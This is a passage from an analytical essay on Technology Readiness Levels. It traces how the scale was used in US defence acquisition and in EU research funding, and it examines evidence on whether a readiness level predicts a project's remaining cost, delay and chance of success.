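In the American system, the levels matter most at *milestones*, the decisions that let a programme move to its next phase. Milestone B opens engineering and manufacturing development, and Milestone C opens production. Under the guidebook, critical technologies should be at level 7 by Milestone C. Congress created a certification requirement for Milestone B in 2006. According to the guidebook, the responsible official had to certify that the programme's technology had been demonstrated in a relevant environment, which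 is the wording of levels 5 and 6. GAO had asked for level 7 at Milestone B, so the legal minimum was at least one level lower than the auditors wanted.

The rules about who should assess readiness also changed. The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* (2009) assigned the assessment to an independent team of experts. Certain classes of major programme had to follow the deskbook's practices "as a condition for certification" (quoted in Liang, *TRA Deskbook Released*, 2009). In the same year, Congress required the certifying official to rely on an independent review. PPI's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Guidance*, a summary by a systems engineering training company, instead describes the programme's own manager conducting the assessment with help from independent experts.

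In December 2024, Congress replaced the certification with a list of factors to consider. The U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* now requires the official to ensure that there is enough information to justify entering the next phase, and that the programme has made sensible trade-offs among cost, schedule, technical feasibility and performance. Its *Independent technical risk assessments* section requires an assessment before Milestone B that identifies any critical technology not yet proven in a relevant environment. The official must still find out which technologies are immature, but has more discretion over what to do about them.

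The 2023 guidebook predates this change and is advisory. It adapts the scale to much more than spacecraft. At level 7, a prototype may operate in an aircraft, a ground vehicle or space. Because soldiers use equipment in many places, a few demonstrations in favourable conditions are not enough, even to show that a technology works in a relevant environment. The evidence has to cover every use the military intends, though assessors may test the important uses and rely on accepted analysis for the rest.

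Software has its own table. At level 6, a prototype has to handle realistic problems at full scale, and its makers should check its security. At level 9, the software has worked in real operations, and a team is in place to maintain it and fix defects. The solar array in the earlier example needed no such team because its design would not change after launch.

The Department of Defense also admits that the definitions "often fail to account for all situations", so assessors must decide whether an achievement that doesn't match the wording is equivalent. It describes further scales for manufacturing, integration, whole systems and maintenance. In 2025, it added a scale for how ready a technology is for the people who will use it (*DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025). These additions show how much a TRL leaves out when the buyer needs thousands of working copies and people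 trained to use them.

### From European spacecraft to European research

The European Space Agency (ESA) adopted the scale in the mid-2000s. Héder writes that ESA's 2008 handbook followed NASA so closely that it reused NASA's drawing of the levels as a thermometer. In 2013, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 16290, a standard for space systems that gives three examples of each level and lists what a team must document to claim that level. ESA replaced its own definitions with the standard's, while NASA kept its own. The scale needed little adaptation because European engineers were building similar hardware for the same environment.

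In 2009, the European Commission, the EU's executive, identified several "key enabling technologies", including nanotechnology, biotechnology and advanced materials, on which it thought industrial strength depended. It then appointed an expert group of representatives from large industries to advise on them. The group reported in 2011 that Europe produced plenty of research but turned too little of it into products, a gap often called the *valley of death*. It described the gap in terms of TRLs, with Europe strong at the low levels and weak at reaching level 9, and recommended that the Commission use the scale throughout its research funding, which covered far more than space.

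Many companies in these industries already used TRLs because they supplied ESA or the armed forces. Héder therefore thinks the scale spread to all EU research as a side effect of a turn towards industrial policy. He found no sign that anyone had first established whether the scale suited every field.

The Commission put the recommendation into practice in Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. A call for proposals might be for work on paper-based electronics that started at level 3 and aimed for level 5. Nanotechnology calls were typically for work that started at level 4 or 5 and aimed for level 6. The health programme and the programme for speculative future technologies didn't use the scale. Horizon Europe, which succeeded Horizon 2020, also uses TRLs.

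A level had become a condition for receiving money, and its definition had changed too.

| Level | NASA, 1995 | Pentagon, 2023 | Horizon 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Parts work in a relevant environment | The same | Technology works in a relevant environment, which for key enabling technologies means an industrial one |
| 7 | A prototype works in space | A prototype works in its operational environment, such as an aircraft, a vehicle or space | A prototype works in its operational environment |
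| 9 | The system has succeeded on a mission | The system has succeeded under mission conditions, as shown in operational tests | The system works in its operational environment, or, for key enabling technologies, manufacturers produce it competitively |

The last entry adds a commercial condition that NASA never had. Héder objects that the expert group and Horizon 2020 treated the whole scale as a path from idea to market, although a technology can work and still find no buyers. In an example from GAO's study, Ford's night vision had reached level 8 when the Jaguar team rejected it for missing its cost target. To cover this kind of risk, Australia's renewable energy agency created a separate six-level *Commercial Readiness Index*, which begins with a hypothetical business case and ends when banks treat the technology as an ordinary investment.

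### What the scale lost as it spread

Héder argues that the scale became less precise the further it moved from space programmes. NASA and the Pentagon had assessment guidelines and independent reviewers, whereas Horizon 2020 gave applicants a short phrase for each level. Space, weapons and to some extent software had handbooks from elsewhere, but other fields had no agreed standard for what a laboratory had to show to claim level 5. Héder predicted that applicants would become confused or choose whichever level helped them get funding.

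The expectations about cost disappeared as well. NASA's 1991 plan gave a third of its technology money to research up to level 5 and the rest to more focused work that reached level 7. In 2008, a chief scientist at Boeing reported that most of the company's projects reached level 6 before it had committed a tenth of their total funds. By contrast, Horizon 2020's Fast Track to Innovation scheme offered one to two million euros, and at most three million, for a project to reach level 9. Other parts of Horizon 2020 paid similar amounts for work that stopped at level 6 or 7.

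Héder concludes that the later stages were badly underfunded. The scheme paid 70 per cent of a project's costs, so even the largest grant meant a total budget of only about 4.3 million euros. That would hardly pay for a new aircraft part, but it might be enough for a small company's software or sensor. Boeing's experience does not show what the later levels cost in other industries, and the Commission had no figures of its own for each field.

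He also criticises the expert group for treating failure as something good planning could eliminate. The group described the return on investment in demonstration projects as "de-facto guaranteed". Héder calculates that if 5 per cent of technologies drop out at each of the eight steps from level 1 to level 9, 66 per cent reach the end. If 20 per cent drop out at each step, only 17 per cent do. He doesn't claim that either rate is typical, but argues that a funder who sees few technologies reach level 9 cannot tell from this alone whether anything has gone wrong.

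NASA's plan allowed for failure. Each year, the agency ended enough research projects to free 15 to 20 per cent of the basic technology budget for new ones. Héder estimates that 50 to 60 per cent of projects would drop out this way over five years, while compounding the annual rates gives 56 to 67 per cent. Neither range is a reliable failure rate, because some of these projects may have finished their work.

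The timing of handovers matters too. NASA's research and mission programmes overlapped on some levels, and GAO wanted research organisations involved until at least level 6. Horizon 2020 could fund one group to reach level 6 and another to continue from there, with no overlap. Héder expects the second group to struggle, because much of what engineers know about a new device is never documented.

### The case for a common vocabulary

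Héder grants that the scale could be useful to the EU. Engineers and companies across Europe have different training and habits, and a common set of terms could help them work together. A laboratory that reads a call for projects at levels 5 to 7 knows that the money is for realistic tests and prototypes, not basic experiments. For that purpose, it hardly matters if two applicants' ratings differ by a level.

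The disagreement matters more when a funder uses the level to choose between proposals, or when a company relies on it to take over someone else's technology. At Ford, the vocabulary worked because researchers and product managers had also agreed on standards for judging readiness, and every new technology went through the same process. Héder notes that in its 2014 recommendations on the scale as a policy tool, the European Association of Research and Technology Organisations (EARTO), which represents applied research institutes, had already pointed out a similar need to tailor the levels to different fields. Héder wants handbooks for each discipline, so he objects less to the scale than to using it before those handbooks are written.

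Neither side had much evidence about results. When Héder wrote in 2016 and 2017, hardly any of the projects that had to use TRLs had ended, and he said it was too early to tell whether the policy had helped or harmed European research. He infers that the scale works in defence and space from its wide adoption and a lack of critical papers. But many suppliers adopted TRLs because their customers required them, so wide adoption is weak evidence of how well the scale works.

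## Why maturity is not distance

Many people read a readiness level as a measure of distance. KTN's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*, a guide from a British innovation network, compares development to a journey from the laboratory to the market, with the level marking how far a technology has come. Bakke and Haskins (2018), who surveyed how organisations use the scale, write that a level also indicates an assumed amount of remaining technical risk. A manager who reads the scale as distance and hears that a new engine is at level 6 of 9 will conclude that it has covered most of the distance to market.

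That conclusion depends on four premises. The steps between levels must be roughly equal in cost or time. Technologies that begin to climb the scale must generally reach the top. The remaining steps must be about as hard for one technology as for another. And the assessors must have listed every part that could delay the project.

El-Khoury and Kenley (2020) list similar assumptions behind models that forecast cost and schedule from TRLs. The levels must mark consecutive points of progress, the steps must differ measurably from one another, and the pattern must be consistent across technologies. The steps need not be equal. If reaching level 7 always took three times as long as reaching level 6, a forecaster could allow for it, but this becomes harder when the pattern changes from one technology to the next.

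### Steps of unequal cost

The cost notes in Mankins's 1995 white paper already show that the steps between levels are unequal. Besides the multiples he gave for levels 4 and 5, he wrote that level 7 costs a significant fraction of level 8. Level 6 costs a fraction of level 7 if the test can be run on the ground, but nearly as much if it has to be run in space. Level 9 costs less than level 8 because it may involve only the launch and the first thirty days of operation.

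Some invented figures that fit his notes show the effect. Suppose a project spends $1 million to reach level 3, then $3 million on level 4, $9 million on level 5, $15 million on level 6, $50 million on level 7, $100 million on level 8 and $30 million on level 9. By the end of level 6 it has spent $28 million out of $208 million, or 13 per cent. If the level 6 test has to take place in space, and the level costs $45 million instead, the share rises to 24 per cent. Both versions of the project have reached level 6 of 9, but neither has spent close to two-thirds of its budget.

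Héder cites a Boeing finding that most projects reach level 6 before the company has committed 10 per cent of their funds. It comes from a talk by David Whelan, Boeing's chief scientist for defence. In his slides, *Impact of Technology Readiness Levels on Aerospace R&D* (Whelan, 2008), the statement is a caption on the schedule of one programme, the Airborne Laser, an aircraft meant to shoot down ballistic missiles. It concerns that programme's subsystems, not Boeing's projects in general. When Whelan gave the talk again five months later, he changed the wording to say that most subsystems "should" reach level 6 by that point, as shown in the slides a colleague reproduced in *Debrief of Dr. Whelan's TRL and Aerospace & R&D Risk Management* (Waganer, 2009). The 10 per cent is therefore probably better read as a planning target than as a measurement.

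It is also unclear what total the 10 per cent refers to. The Airborne Laser's plan included $3.7 billion for production and $4.9 billion for twenty years of operation. If the total includes these costs, much of the remaining 90 per cent would pay for building and flying aircraft rather than for maturing technology.

NASA's accounts offer firmer evidence. In *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015) estimated the size of each step from the archived costs of recent flight missions, and of several instruments on a Mars rover mission. They took the costs at the dates of NASA's formal reviews and matched each review to an approximate level. The costs followed an S-shaped curve, steepest between levels 6 and 8, but the steps varied between technologies. Correcting for differences in how long missions spent at each step reduced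 the variability by 30 per cent, so a good part of the apparent difference between technologies came from the way programmes ran. The reviews only approximate the levels, though, and spending after the design reviews includes the ordinary cost of building a spacecraft.

A defender of the inference could still argue that most of the uncertainty is resolved by level 6, even if most of the spending comes later. NASA takes a similar position, treating a new technology at level 6 as about as risky as an ordinary new design. But Whelan reported that at Boeing, although TRLs had smoothed development up to level 6, the step from level 6 to level 7 was still often difficult.

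Other writers have tried to fix the numbers. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, pointed out that averaging ordinal levels introduces errors, and estimated a value for each level so that the intervals between levels would be meaningful. He used the analytic hierarchy process, which turns judgements about pairs of items into weights. But a better measure of maturity is still not a measure of the work remaining. IEEE TEMS's *Predicting the Efforts to Progress on the TRL Scale*, a briefing for technology managers, scores the average increase in effort at each level. It recommends calibrating the scores for each sector on past projects, which implies that one set of scores won't fit every field.

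### Technologies that never reach level 9

Mankins wrote that all technologies in actual systems go through levels 8 and 9 "by definition". This is true only because actual systems exclude the technologies that failed. The timelines of terrain relative navigation and the chevron nozzle have the same bias, since both technologies reached the end of the scale. Whelan's list helps correct this bias by describing what happens when a programme relies on immature technology. Engineers replace the failed technology with a fallback, the project often misses its requirements, and the customer often cancels the programme.

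Héder's drop-out calculation also works for technologies that start above level 1. If a fraction *d* drops out at each step, the share that gets from level 1 to level 9 is (1 − *d*)⁸. The exponent is six for a technology that starts at level 3 and three for one that starts at level 6. The first column of results below is Héder's, and the other two extend it.

| Loss at each step | Reach level 9 from level 1 | From level 3 | From level 6 |
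|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 74% | 86% |
| 10% | 43% | 53% | 73% |
| 15% | 27% | 38% | 61% |
| 20% | 17% | 26% | 51% |

The table partly supports the inference. Within any one row, a technology at level 6 has a better chance of reaching level 9 than one at level 3, but the order can reverse across rows. A technology at level 3 in a field that loses 5 per cent at each step has a 74 per cent chance, while one at level 6 in a field that loses 20 per cent has only a 51 per cent chance. To turn a technology's level into a chance of success, a manager therefore needs the drop-out rate for that kind of technology. Héder leaves establishing such rates for each industry and level as a challenging subject for research. Assuming the same rate at every step is also a simplification, because losses could easily cluster at one or two steps.

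Technologies also drop out for reasons unrelated to whether they work. NASA ended research projects every year to make room for new ones, so even a good record of drop-outs would mix projects that failed technically with projects that ended because budgets or priorities changed.

### Rating the difficulty that remains

BP's subsea valves were at level 3 and needed only a pressure test, but other technologies at level 3 need a discovery. Three years after his white paper on TRLs, Mankins proposed a second rating in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty (R&D3)* (1998). It complements the TRL by rating how hard the rest of the development will be. Each of its five grades gives a probability that a normal research effort will succeed, which includes meeting the goals for performance, reliability and cost.

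| Grade | Chance of success | Approaches to pursue | Mankins's example of a new engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 99% | One, for a short time | Twice the thrust of an existing engine |
| II | 90% | One, early enough to try another if it fails | Fires a few times, where the existing engine is expendable |
| III | 80% | At least two | Fires tens of times |
| IV | 50% | Several, early enough to change the whole system concept | Breathes air and fires hundreds of times, where existing engines are expendable rockets |
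| V | 10–20% | Basic research before anyone can refine a design | None; the technology needs a breakthrough in physics, chemistry or a similar field |

A lower probability of success raises cost because the team has to try more approaches, as the column on approaches shows. Suppose a team wants at least a 95 per cent chance that one of its approaches works, and each succeeds or fails independently. At grade III, two approaches are enough, because the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. At grade IV the team needs five, since four would leave a 6 per cent chance that all fail. Real approaches tend to share materials, suppliers and physics, so the true number would be higher. Two technologies at the same TRL can therefore need very different budgets before anyone can safely rely on them.

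*Using the Advancement Degree of Difficulty (AD2) as an input to Risk* (Bilbro, 2008) sets out a finer scale with nine grades. A high grade is bad, unlike a high TRL. At grade 1, the item already exists and needs at most minor changes, and Bilbro puts the risk at zero. The risk rises by ten percentage points a grade to 50 per cent at grade 6, where the new work resembles earlier work in only some of the critical areas and the team should pursue two approaches. It then jumps to 70 per cent at grade 7 and reaches 90 per cent at grade 9, where nobody has a promising approach and basic research has to come first.

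Bilbro based the grades on the developers' experience. For each part of the system, assessors ask whether the team has the people, skills, tools and facilities to design, manufacture, test and operate it, and to write its software. They are supposed to use the answers to estimate how likely something is to go wrong, and the cost and time needed to prevent it. An advancement degree of difficulty therefore depends on the team as well as the technology. A company that has built ten similar engines and a company that has built none could correctly give the same design, at the same TRL, quite different grades.

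The appendix to NASA's systems engineering handbook describes a process in which assessors first establish the TRL and then rate the difficulty of advancing it. Projects use the difficulty rating for early cost and schedule plans and to choose fallback options. The last assessment, just before the preliminary design review, covers only maturity, so nobody formally rates the difficulty of the step that Whelan found hard. Leaving out that rating makes sense if everything beyond level 6 is ordinary engineering.

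### A less mature project with better odds

Suppose an agency is considering a reusable launcher and a satellite, each depending on three new technologies. The launcher's technologies are all at level 6. Its fuel tank is at difficulty grade I, its navigation sensor at grade II and its air-breathing engine at grade IV. A prototype of the engine has run under simulated flight conditions, but the engine must still survive hundreds of flights at an acceptable cost. The satellite needs a thruster, a battery and a transmitter, each a modest extension of a proven device. All three are at grade I and level 3. They are at level 3 because the team has done only calculations and small laboratory experiments.

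If each project needs all three of its technologies to succeed, its chance is the product of theirs:

| Project | TRL under the weakest-link rule | Calculation | Chance that all three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 6 | 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.50 | 45% |
| Satellite | 3 | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 | 97% |

The satellite is three levels behind and more than twice as likely to succeed.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes *independence*, meaning that whether one technology succeeds has no effect on the chances of the others. In a real project, a budget cut or the loss of a good test engineer could harm all three at once, but the assumption hardly matters in this example. Even if the technologies are dependent, the launcher cannot be more likely to succeed than its engine, which has a 50 per cent chance. The launcher's chance of failure cannot exceed the sum of the three separate chances of failure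 (1, 10 and 50 per cent), so its chance of success is at least 39 per cent. By the same reasoning, the satellite's chance of success is between 97 and 99 per cent.

The example shows that the less mature project can have better odds, but not that this is common. A technology that has truly reached level 6 has already passed tests that would have exposed many of its problems, so grade IV should be rare at that level. The satellite may well take longer, too, because its technologies have six steps left and the launcher's have three. An agency that needed something to fly within four years might therefore still prefer the launcher. Distance includes probability, time and cost, and a project can be closer to its goal on one of these and farther on another.

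The agency can use the difficulty grades to decide where to spend. Perfecting the tank and sensor would raise the launcher's chance of success only from 45 to 50 per cent. Adding a second, independent engine design would raise the engine's chance to 75 per cent and the launcher's to 67 per cent. The TRLs don't distinguish the engine from the tank or sensor, because all are at 6.

### Parts missing from the list

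The satellite has a 97 per cent chance of success only if nothing but the thruster, battery and transmitter could stop it. If the assessors have overlooked one more part with a 50 per cent chance of failure, the true figure is about 49 per cent. Rating the listed parts more carefully would not reveal the mistake.

According to NASA's appendix, projects can miss important technologies at the concept stage because the design is too vague for a detailed assessment. NASA recommends working from a full breakdown of the product into systems, subsystems and components instead of a list of things that seem new. Equipment that has already flown also often causes surprises, because projects put it into new designs and environments without planning for the development this requires. Some projects fail because they didn't understand how mature their technology was, or how much time and money they needed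 in reserve. NASA suggests that this is a larger cause of failure than poorly defined requirements, which reviews held afterwards often blame.

Sometimes another organisation is responsible for the missing part. Whelan describes the American F-3 fighter of the mid-1950s, whose customer told the airframe contractor to design around the specified performance of an engine that did not exist yet. The early aircraft had too little thrust, although the programme eventually succeeded. An airframe team that rated only its own work could have reported high readiness levels throughout. After this experience, the customer specified two engines for its next aircraft, and the contractor insisted on designing around an existing engine.

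A difficulty rating does not solve this problem, because assessors apply it to the same list. Bilbro's questions about people and facilities may reveal some omissions, such as a test that no available chamber can run, but they cannot reveal a part that nobody has thought of.

### Experts' guesses and how to check them

The obvious objection to difficulty ratings is that they replace a record of tests with an opinion about the future. Assessors can support a TRL with a test report, but no document proves that an engine has a 50 per cent chance of success. Neither Mankins nor Bilbro derived his percentages from the outcomes of past projects, and the round numbers look like labels for "hard" and "very hard".

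A later use of Mankins's grades strengthens the objection. *A Performance-Based Technology Assessment Methodology to Support DoD Acquisition* (Mahafza, Componation and Tippett, 2005) keeps his five grades but assigns them chances of failure of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. A grade III technology therefore has a 50 per cent chance of failure, compared with 20 per cent under Mankins's figures. Technologists who overrate maturity out of optimism will probably also underrate the difficulty ahead.

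Mahafza and colleagues tried to reduce the role of opinion by combining the grade with a measurement. If *A* is the share of the required performance that a technology has achieved so far, and *D* is its chance of failure, their risk index is

1 − *A* ÷ (1 + (1 − *A*) × *D*)

A technology that delivers all of the required performance scores 0, whatever its grade. But the score depends much more on measured performance than on the forecast chance of success. A technology halfway to its target scores 0.50 if success is certain and only 0.67 if failure is certain, so a manager would learn little from the index about whether the remaining half was achievable.

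A better reply to the objection is that a manager who infers distance from a TRL is also guessing, by implicitly assuming that all technologies at the same level are equally hard to finish. If the manager states a probability instead, colleagues can at least dispute it. Bilbro's grades also rest partly on facts, since a reviewer can check whether a team has built something similar before, although the percentage assigned to the answer is still a judgement.

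A decision may also stay the same despite large errors in the ratings. The figures of Mahafza and colleagues lower the launcher's chance to 19 per cent and the satellite's to 73 per cent, which still leaves the satellite well ahead. With Mankins's figures for the launcher, the satellite would lose its lead only if each of its technologies had less than a 76 per cent chance instead of 99. If the two projects had started at 60 and 65 per cent, the same uncertainty would have made the comparison worthless.

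An agency can also measure errors in experts' probabilities by keeping its old ratings and counting how many of the technologies rated at 90 per cent succeeded. It would have to define success in advance and record how many approaches each project tried, since a fallback that works can hide a wrong forecast. A modest sample could reveal a serious error. If twenty independent technologies were rated at 99 per cent, the probability that all of them succeeded would be 82 per cent if the ratings were right, but only 12 per cent if each technology's true chance was 90 per cent.

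## What the records show about levels, delay and cost

Researchhave checked TRLs against project records in two ways. Some compare a project's level at the start with how far it later overran its budget or schedule. Others count the years technologies took to move from one level to the next. An overrun depends on the plan as well as the technology, since a project that is planned to take twenty years and does so has no delay, however far from its goal it started. Only the years between levels measure distance directly, and few people have recorded them.

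### Overruns in weapons programmes

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) covered 62 American weapons programmes with a combined cost of more than $950 billion. The auditors called a programme mature if all its critical technologies had reached level 7, or level 6 for satellites, when product development began. They compared each programme's first full estimates of cost and schedule with its latest ones.

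| Average change from the first full estimate | Mature at the start | Immature at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | +2.6% | +32.3% |
| Schedule | Less than 1 month late | More than 20 months late |
| Total cost per weapon | Less than +1% | +30% |

A year earlier, GAO had reviewed 52 programmes and found that development costs grew by 4.8 per cent in the mature ones and 34.9 per cent in the rest. The two reviews agree closely, but weapons take many years to develop, so many of the same programmes were probably in both, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

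The figure of 62 also overstates the sample. GAO had ratings from the start of development for only 37 programmes, and 16 per cent of these, or about six, were mature. The average of 2.6 per cent is therefore based on six programmes at most. If one of them had overrun by 50 per cent, the average would have been about 10 per cent. The programmes' own offices supplied the ratings, and in most cases the auditors did not check the levels or the choice of critical technologies.

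The auditors also applied the Pentagon's lower standard, which required only level 6. About twelve programmes met it, and their development costs grew by 8.4 per cent on average. If this is a simple average that includes the six mature programmes, costs for the other six grew by about 14 per cent. Cost growth would then fall steadily as the starting level rises. That pattern would support the auditors' case better than a comparison of two groups, though there are only a handful of programmes at each level.

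The overruns also had causes other than immature technology. WIN-T, a battlefield communications network for the Army, began development in 2003 with only three of its twelve critical technologies close to maturity. By late 2006 its estimated development cost had risen by 61 per cent, and its planned schedule had grown from 78 months to 133. But the Army had also changed the requirements so that the network could serve a new family of combat vehicles, and had moved $655 million from the network's future budget to more urgent needs. GAO did not try to separate such causes, so its average for each starting readiness level includes the whole overrun, whatever caused it.

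Programmes with mature technology could still face delays and redesign. The Marines' Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, an armoured vehicle that could also travel by sea, had mature technologies and a stable design when tests before production exposed reliability failures, so the Marines delayed production and changed the design.

Holding a readiness assessment may not keep a programme on plan, even if mature technology does. Olechowski and colleagues report that Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi found no significant correlation between conducting a formal assessment and either the quality of the system or the performance of the programme. Olechowski and colleagues also cite a study of 37 weapon systems in which guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns.

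Both results can be true, because finding that a part is immature saves time only if managers then postpone development, replace the part or relax the requirement. In 1999, GAO found that programme managers often had no power to do any of these. The lack of a correlation is also weak evidence that assessments are useless, because a study can miss a real effect if its sample is small or very mixed.

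### Slippage in 28 space programmes

*Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) compared 28 NASA programmes by individual level instead of sorting them into two groups. It gave each programme a single level by averaging the levels of its components, weighted by each component's share of the cost, and rounding down. An average of 4.62 counted as level 4. It defined slippage as the delay divided by the original schedule, so a programme planned for five years that took six had slipped by 20 per cent.

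They then fitted a curve to the average slippage at each level:

average slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

Under this formula, each additional level at the start cuts the expected slippage by about 43 per cent. They fitted a similar curve to the worst slippage at each level, and the last column below comes from that curve.

| Level at the start | Observed average slippage | Average on the fitted curve | Worst case on the fitted curve |
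|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% |

The averages fall at every step, but programmes at the same level varied widely. At each level, including level 4, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. In the worst case at level 4, a programme would take about three times as long as planned. Dubos and colleagues were surprised that any programme at level 4 or 5 had kept to its schedule, and guessed that its managers had allowed extra time in the plan. If so, these programmes may have been as far from completion as the others but had more realistic schedules.

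Dubos and colleagues also used the curves to suggest how much spare time to put in a schedule. A programme that starts at level 6 and adds 30 per cent to its estimate would still have an even chance of finishing late. Adding 43 per cent would reduce that chance to 20 per cent, and adding 56 per cent would reduce it to 5 per cent. These figures assume that slippage follows a normal distribution. The researchers acknowledged that 28 programmes, fewer than six per level, were too few to establish that it does.

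The curve for average slippage fits the averages well, but this does not show that it can predict what happens to any one programme. Its R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, is 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the curve was fitted to only five points, one for each level, and averaging the programmes at each level had already removed most of the differences between them.

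Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, re-examined the same 28 programmes and disputed several of these claims. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, report his results. When he related schedule change to level in the underlying data, he got an R² of 0.26. When he repeated the calculations of Dubos and colleagues and adjusted for the small number of data points, he got 0.52 and 0.02. An R² of 0.26 means that the level at the start accounts for about a quarter of the variation in delay.

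An agency that runs dozens of programmes could still use the averages, because early and late finishes would partly cancel out across its budget. The averages are much less useful to the manager of a single programme. El-Khoury and Kenley add that a low level is a better indicator of the chance of an overrun than of its size, so a manager may know that an overrun is likely without knowing how much money to set aside.

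Dubos and Saleh, two of the three researchers, later agreed in *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio* that maturity alone cannot explain how much schedules slip. They point to 18 NASA missions launched since the late 1990s. Most launched later than NASA had expected at the preliminary design review, and eight were more than a year late. NASA now asks for level 6 by that review, so many of these delays arose at a stage when the technology is supposed to be ready.

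Dubos and Saleh added the number of instruments to their model because a spacecraft cannot launch until its slowest instrument is ready. If each of five instruments independently has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is only 33 per cent. A delay to one instrument can also affect the rest of the schedule. On SBIRS, a group of American missile-warning satellites, engineers had to modify the first infrared sensor 39 times to reduce electrical interference, which delayed the sensor by ten months and put the rest of the schedule at risk.

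### Years from one level to the next

Peisen and colleagues came closest to measuring distance directly. In a 1999 study for NASA's Langley Research Center, they interviewed NASA staff about 19 aeronautical technologies and recorded how long each had taken to move from one level to the next. Seven had reached level 6 and the other twelve had reached level 9. El-Khoury and Kenley reprint the data used to calculate the figures below.

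| Technology | Years from level 1 to 6 | Years from level 6 to 9 | Share of the time gone at level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-icing by electrical pulses | 4.0 | 12.0 | 25% |
| Supercritical wing, for flight near the speed of sound | 5.5 | 14.0 | 28% |
| Runway grooves | 1.5 | 3.0 | 33% |
| Wing for light aircraft | 5.0 | 8.5 | 37% |
| Engine monitoring | 3.0 | 5.0 | 38% |
| Propfan, an engine with exposed fan blades | 8.5 | 9.5 | 47% |
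| Tiltrotor, for aircraft that take off like helicopters | 28.0 | 19.0 | 60% |
| Airport ground traffic system | 2.1 | 1.3 | 62% |
| Graphite-fibre engine bushings | 9.5 | 5.7 | 63% |
| Flight controls using optical fibre | 20.5 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Flow visualisation | 11.0 | 1.5 | 88% |
| Airflow measurement using tracer particles | 12.0 | 1.4 | 90% |

At level 6, the technologies had between 1.3 and 19 years to go. The two with the least time left were an airport information system and a measuring technique, neither of which has to fly as part of an aircraft. But that difference doesn't fully explain the time left, since optical flight controls took only 4.5 years after level 6, while runway grooves took 3.

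The median, or middle, duration of each of the eight steps is between 1 and 1.4 years, but individual steps took anywhere from no time to 22 years. A technology's total time depends heavily on whether it stalls at any step. A forecast of three or four more years for a technology at level 6, based only on the medians, would have been badly wrong for most of the twelve technologies.

El-Khoury and Kenley used the data to test GAO's advice to wait for level 7. For each level, they measured how much the time remaining until level 9 varied. The standard deviation was more than ten years at every level up to 5, fell to 5.6 years at level 6 and continued to fall after that. They considered this strong support for GAO's threshold.

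The sharp drop comes almost entirely from the tiltrotor, which took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Without it, the standard deviation is 4.6 years at level 5, 4.4 at level 6 and 3.7 at level 7. The uncertainty still shrinks as fewer steps remain, but it doesn't suddenly become small at any level. The data support the general advice to wait for more evidence, but not the choice of a particular level.

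El-Khoury and Kenley found that technologies that moved quickly through one early step tended to move quickly through the next ones, up to level 5. The correlation between the time from level 2 to 3 and the time from level 3 to 4 was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But the time spent on early steps was almost no help in predicting the time from level 6 to 7 or from level 7 to 8. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest this is because, around level 6, a laboratory passes the technology to the people who develop the operational system.

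El-Khoury and Kenley also compared several forecasting methods. The best one used a technology's earlier steps to predict later ones, with 15 per cent less error than quoting the median. All the methods did worse in the later steps, where only twelve technologies provided data. El-Khoury and Kenley warned that their best method might have fitted the quirks of this small sample, and recommended the median until someone had tested the method on more data.

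The dates are uncertain because the interviewees assigned levels from memory, sometimes decades after the event, and Peisen and colleagues smoothed the figures where people could not remember. For the graphite-fibre bushings, the table of individual steps gives 1.9 years for each of the eight steps, which looks like a known total divided by eight.

El-Khoury and Kenley had a much larger set, 582 Army technologies, but its dates were planned rather than actual. To check whether the levels divide development into meaningfully different steps, they compared the time for single steps with the time for two steps together, and found clear differences. This test is easy to pass, because two steps almost always take longer than one of them. The result shows that the individual steps take a noticeable amount of time, but it doesn't show that a manager can forecast how long any of them will take.

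Smoker and Smith used the Pentagon's regular reports on its major programmes to estimate readiness levels and relate them to cost growth. *It's All Rocket Science* (Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley, 2012) bases a timeline of GPS on their work. The timeline starts with the discovery that a satellite's radio signal reveals its orbit. It reaches level 6, the launch and testing of an early GPS satellite, after 16.3 years, and level 9, the full operational constellation, after 22.7. These cannot be calendar years, because the timeline allows only 6.4 years between the two levels, whereas the constellation became fully operational in 1995, about 17 years after the first GPS satellite flew. Researchers should treat timelines of obscure technologies with caution if durations can differ this much for one as well documented as GPS.

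Crépin and colleagues also asked whether data from different industries could be combined in one model. The US Department of Energy had rated its methods for stabilising nuclear materials on a different maturity scale, so they converted its scores into TRLs. They found that the times between levels were statistically similar to those in the NASA data. But they tried 33 ways of converting the scores before settling on one, and some of the similarity may come from that choice. The data also covered only a few of the steps between levels, and with so few cases, a test can easily miss a real difference between the two industries.

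*Using TRLs to Predict the Future* (Schendt, 2022) uses historical TRL data to simulate schedules for American nuclear weapons programmes. It simulates a programme many times with durations drawn at random from past cases, which gives a range of possible completion dates instead of one. This is a sensible way to present the uncertainty, but the range can only be as good as the past cases.

### Projects missing from the records

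Like the timelines of terrain relative navigation and the chevron nozzle, this evidence largely leaves out technologies that never reached their goal. El-Khoury and Kenley point out that the aeronautical sample contains only technologies that reached level 6 or 9, so nobody can use it to estimate the risk of cancellation. They also see this as an advantage, because it removes budget cuts and other outside events that would be almost impossible to model. That helps a researcher studying technical work alone, but a sponsor still has to plan for those events.

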